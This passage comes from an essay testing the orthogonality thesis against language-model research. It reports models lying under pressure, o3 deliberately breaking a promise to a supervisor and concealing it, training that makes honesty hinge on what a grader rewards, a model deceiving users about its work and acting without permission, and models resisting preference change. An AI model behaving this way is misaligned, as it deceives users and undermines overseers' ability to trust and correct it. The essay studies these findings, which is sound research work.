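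They also ask how much could go well without full agreement, if groups with different moral views compromise and trade. Two groups that disagree about how to use a forest may both do better by dividing it than by fighting over it. Agents with very different final goals can bargain this way, though a paperclip maximizer would keep a deal only while the other side had something to offer or could enforce the deal.

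## What trained AI systems add to the human record

Language models are the nearest thing we have to capable agents without human motives. They did not grow up as humans, companies have made them far more capable within a few years, and researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times. But they learn from human writing, which contains the results of moral progress. If a model condemns slavery, it may have worked out that slavery is wrong, but it has also learned from many people who already thought so.

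### Inherited values

A company usually builds a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. During post-training, the company uses examples and rewards to make the model helpful and to discourage cruel or dangerous answers. Good values in the finished model could therefore come from the text or from post-training, and neither would show that capability improves goals. Bad values are a little easier to interpret, because if a highly capable model has them, its capability wasn't enough to prevent them, even with post-training.

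Much of a model's grasp of morality comes from the text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven families of models and found that pretraining alone had taught them to distinguish five kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness. Post-training strengthened or weakened these distinctions but didn't create them. (A model can of course distinguish care from loyalty without caring about anyone.)

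A model trained on older books produces older opinions. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had a model called Talkie, trained only on English texts published before 1930, complete sentences about moral questions. Its completions stated that interracial marriages fail because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and endorsed spanking children and executing murderers. Talkie is also less capable than the best modern models, so these completions alone don't prove that the older texts caused the older opinions.

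Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, come closer to proving it. They compared four models of the same size that differed only in the writing about AI in their training text. They then had each model choose between two actions, one of which served the AI at people's expense, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own values. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1 per cent of the total, lowered it to 9 per cent, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51 per cent. On questions that no added document covered, the good examples still reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent, but the bad examples made no difference.

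The extra documents lowered average scores on ability tests by at most 4 percentage points, so models of nearly equal capability can make very different choices because of a small part of their training data. However, the test of those choices measures how a model predicts an AI assistant would behave, which may differ from what the model would do if it had something to gain.

### Whether capable models share better values

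If capability led every mind towards the same moral truths, more capable models should agree more. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and made it say which it preferred. They then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that

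P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

fitted the model's choices as well as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between two values into a probability.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more consistent preferences. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x less than 1 per cent of the time. The more capable models' preferences were also more alike.

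This counts against the independence version, at least for these 23 models, because you can partly predict a model's preferences from its capability. That is true whatever links the two, but the reason for the link matters a great deal for predicting other AI systems. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much the same text. If so, a capable model that learned from different text might have quite different preferences.

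Not all of the shared preferences were good. Larger models generally disliked outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force, which is reassuring. But GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences reversed in future, which fits Bostrom's argument about keeping final goals. These findings come from forced choices between short descriptions, so it is uncertain how much the preferences would guide a model's actions.

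More recently, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found similarity among capable models. The most capable ones clustered almost uniformly around one extreme set of values, some way from the human average, while smaller or less thoroughly trained models were scattered among three such sets. Being far from the average isn't a fault in itself, since the first abolitionists were also far from it. But the paper attributes the clustering to repeated alignment training as well as to capability, and the companies that build the most capable models also tend to do the most alignment training.

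Models are also becoming more alike in matters that have nothing to do with morality. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the passages that models and human readers picked out in 120 web documents. On its agreement scale, two readers scored about 0.04, two models from 2024 scored 0.056, and two models from 2026 scored 0.178. Presumably no universal truth determines which sentences to highlight, so models can converge without discovering one. Their agreement about values is therefore weak evidence that they have discovered moral truths.

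*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) let models repeatedly revise their own instructions, a crude kind of reflection. Over 54 runs, it found three values that every model shared, all present in the first version each model wrote. Later versions added more about safety, care and adapting to circumstances. These results don't support the idea that reflection leads different minds to the same values, which is one way the no-added-difficulty version could fail. They aren't strong evidence against the idea either, because the models could rewrite only their instructions and had learned human values before they started.

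### Knowing the truth and acting on it

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether models that know the truth also tell it. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. They asked a model about the fact several times in a neutral way to find out what it believed. They also gave it a task that pressured it to state something false, for instance in a press statement. They counted its statement as a lie if it contradicted a belief the model had expressed consistently.

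"The MASK Benchmark" tested 30 models and gives detailed results for some of them. None of these was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27 per cent and Grok 2 in 63 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

The second correlation partly reflects how the test works. A model with no consistent belief about a fact can't be counted as lying about it, so a model that knows more has more chances to lie. Larger models may also be better at doing what users want, including making false statements. Ren and colleagues think differences in honesty come mainly from how companies design and fine-tune their models. Still, the result fits poorly with the simple view that agents become morally better as they learn more. If it held for other models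 too, it would count against the independence version, but in the opposite direction from what people who appeal to moral progress expect.

MASK is about factual truth, and a critic could say that moral knowledge is different because it motivates. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is closer to morality. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish its task. In one example, chosen as an illustration, a version of OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that its plan was "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor". It then broke the promise and didn't tell the user.

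An internalist could answer that o3 never sincerely judged the deception to be wrong. That may be true, but o3 recognized the deception well enough to describe it and carried it out anyway. This fits the possibility version, though we can't infer o3's ultimate goals from one broken promise.

### Training that changes what a model pursues

Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether o3 did what its developers intended or whatever it thought would get a high score. Since either aim can produce the same behaviour, they changed what the model believed about the grader, the automatic process that scores its work during training. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the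 reverse.

They did this with versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that rewarded success at tasks and included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. They found a similar change in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

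This finding bears more directly on the default version than any other finding about AI, because the run made a model better at its tasks without any attempt to give it good goals. The result is roughly what a pessimist would predict. But it comes from a single run, and the tendency to side with the grader grew unevenly across kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that has high scores as a final goal from one that pursues them as a means to something else, so the change they found may be in the model's plans rather than its final goals.

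Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI has made freely available. In a version that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests, changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its choice between two ways of writing code by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues then trained three more versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The training worked best for the grader and the leadership. Training the model to please the user was harder, partly because the original already leaned towards the grader.

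One underlying model can therefore be given quite different goals, as the possibility version predicts. Testing the no-added-difficulty version would require checking whether the three models performed their tasks equally well.

Training can also change more than its designers intend. In "emergent misalignment", a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way starts to behave badly in many others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which of its answers would go wrong afterwards. A model's earlier character therefore has some influence on the result, but its capability and the human values in its training text don't reliably protect it. This counts against the hope that a capable agent with good values will always keep them,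 but it doesn't show that any goal can be installed as easily as any other.

A case from September 2026 suggests that even deliberate efforts to give a model good aims can fall short as it becomes more capable. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Astra was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it deceived users more than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that Astra had improved on "model laziness". That improvement may be connected to the unauthorized actions,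 since a model that never gives up on a task is also more likely to overstep its instructions.

One model can't refute a general tendency for capability to improve goals, but the case does show a problem with looking for that tendency in the models that companies sell. If companies hold back capable models that behave badly, the capable models they release will be better behaved than capable models in general.

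### Whether values come with the intelligence

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is more hopeful, arguing that language models absorb human values from text along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. It adds that they have no goals of their own, because their goals come from users' requests. The first claim resembles Railton's idea that learning about the world and learning what matters ethically have a common root.

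The point about inheritance is probably right, and is a good reason to doubt that language models have arbitrary values. But a model absorbs whatever values its text contains. Talkie absorbed the racial attitudes of the 1920s just as later models learned to reject them. The claim about goals fits the evidence less well, since o3 often tried to satisfy the grader rather than the user.

Another argument applies even to agents that never learned from human text. Any agent with a goal has to rank its options and decide which risks are worth taking. A paperclip maximizer, for instance, must decide whether to risk its existing factories on a plan that could either double production or end it permanently. One could call this a simple kind of moral reasoning, in which case some morality emerges in every intelligent agent. An agent with thousands of competing goals would have to weigh them against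 each other, and might therefore be slower to do anything drastic.

But ranking plans by expected paperclips is a morality only in the sense that a burglar's ranking of houses is one. The final goal is still as arbitrary as before, so the argument doesn't refute the possibility version. The suggestion about competing goals is more interesting because it concerns which agents are likely to be dangerous. However, GPT-4o had preferences about hundreds of outcomes and still ranked the value of human lives by country.

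### Separating capability from inheritance

A better test would vary the moral content of the training text separately from the capability of the models. Researchers could prepare three collections of text with the same science, mathematics and practical knowledge. The first would contain ordinary modern writing. The second would replace modern moral views with those of about 1700 but keep human sympathy. In the third, the writers would treat other people's suffering as a purely practical matter, as an engineer treats friction.

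They would then train models of several sizes on each collection and compare models with equal scores on tests of reasoning and planning. For each collection t, they could estimate

V = a(t) + b(t) × C,

where C is a model's capability and V measures how far it protects others at a cost to its own task. The number b(t) shows how much V rises as capability rises. If capability improves any agent's goals, b should be positive even for the third collection. If it does so only for agents that start with human-like sympathy, b should be positive for the second collection and near zero for the third. If models merely inherit the conclusions in their text, b should be near zero for both.

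Existing historical models can't settle this. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on texts published between 1700 and 1913. The model answered 43 per cent of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77 per cent for a smaller modern model. Its training texts lack a century of both science and moral change, so either could explain a difference between its values and a modern model's. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 18 models for nine centuries, but they started from modern Llama 3 models, which had already learned modern values.

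Luo and colleagues warn that post-training with the help of a modern AI also introduces modern attitudes, which they avoided by taking the model's example answers from old documents. The proposed experiment would need similar care, especially if an AI rewrote the text. It would also need a control for the extra training itself, which *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) provides by giving some models the same amount of neutral text.

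Animals would make a good subject for the test, because most human writing takes eating them for granted. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests whether training documents can instil compassion for animals in a model, and whether that compassion survives further training on other subjects. The proposed experiment would instead test whether such compassion appears without those documents as models become more capable. To check that a model wasn't just trying to please the grader, researchers could change its beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

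The main practical difficulty is rewriting the text. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI by cutting about 9 per cent of their documents, but moral attitudes run through novels, histories, medical advice and ordinary conversation. Rewriting all of it without damaging the factual content would be an enormous job. Each of their training runs also took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, so the twelve runs needed for three collections at four levels of capability could take 240,000 hours if each took as long.

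The results would mainly be evidence about the independence and default versions. If the most capable models trained on the third collection remained indifferent to suffering, that would support the possibility version too.
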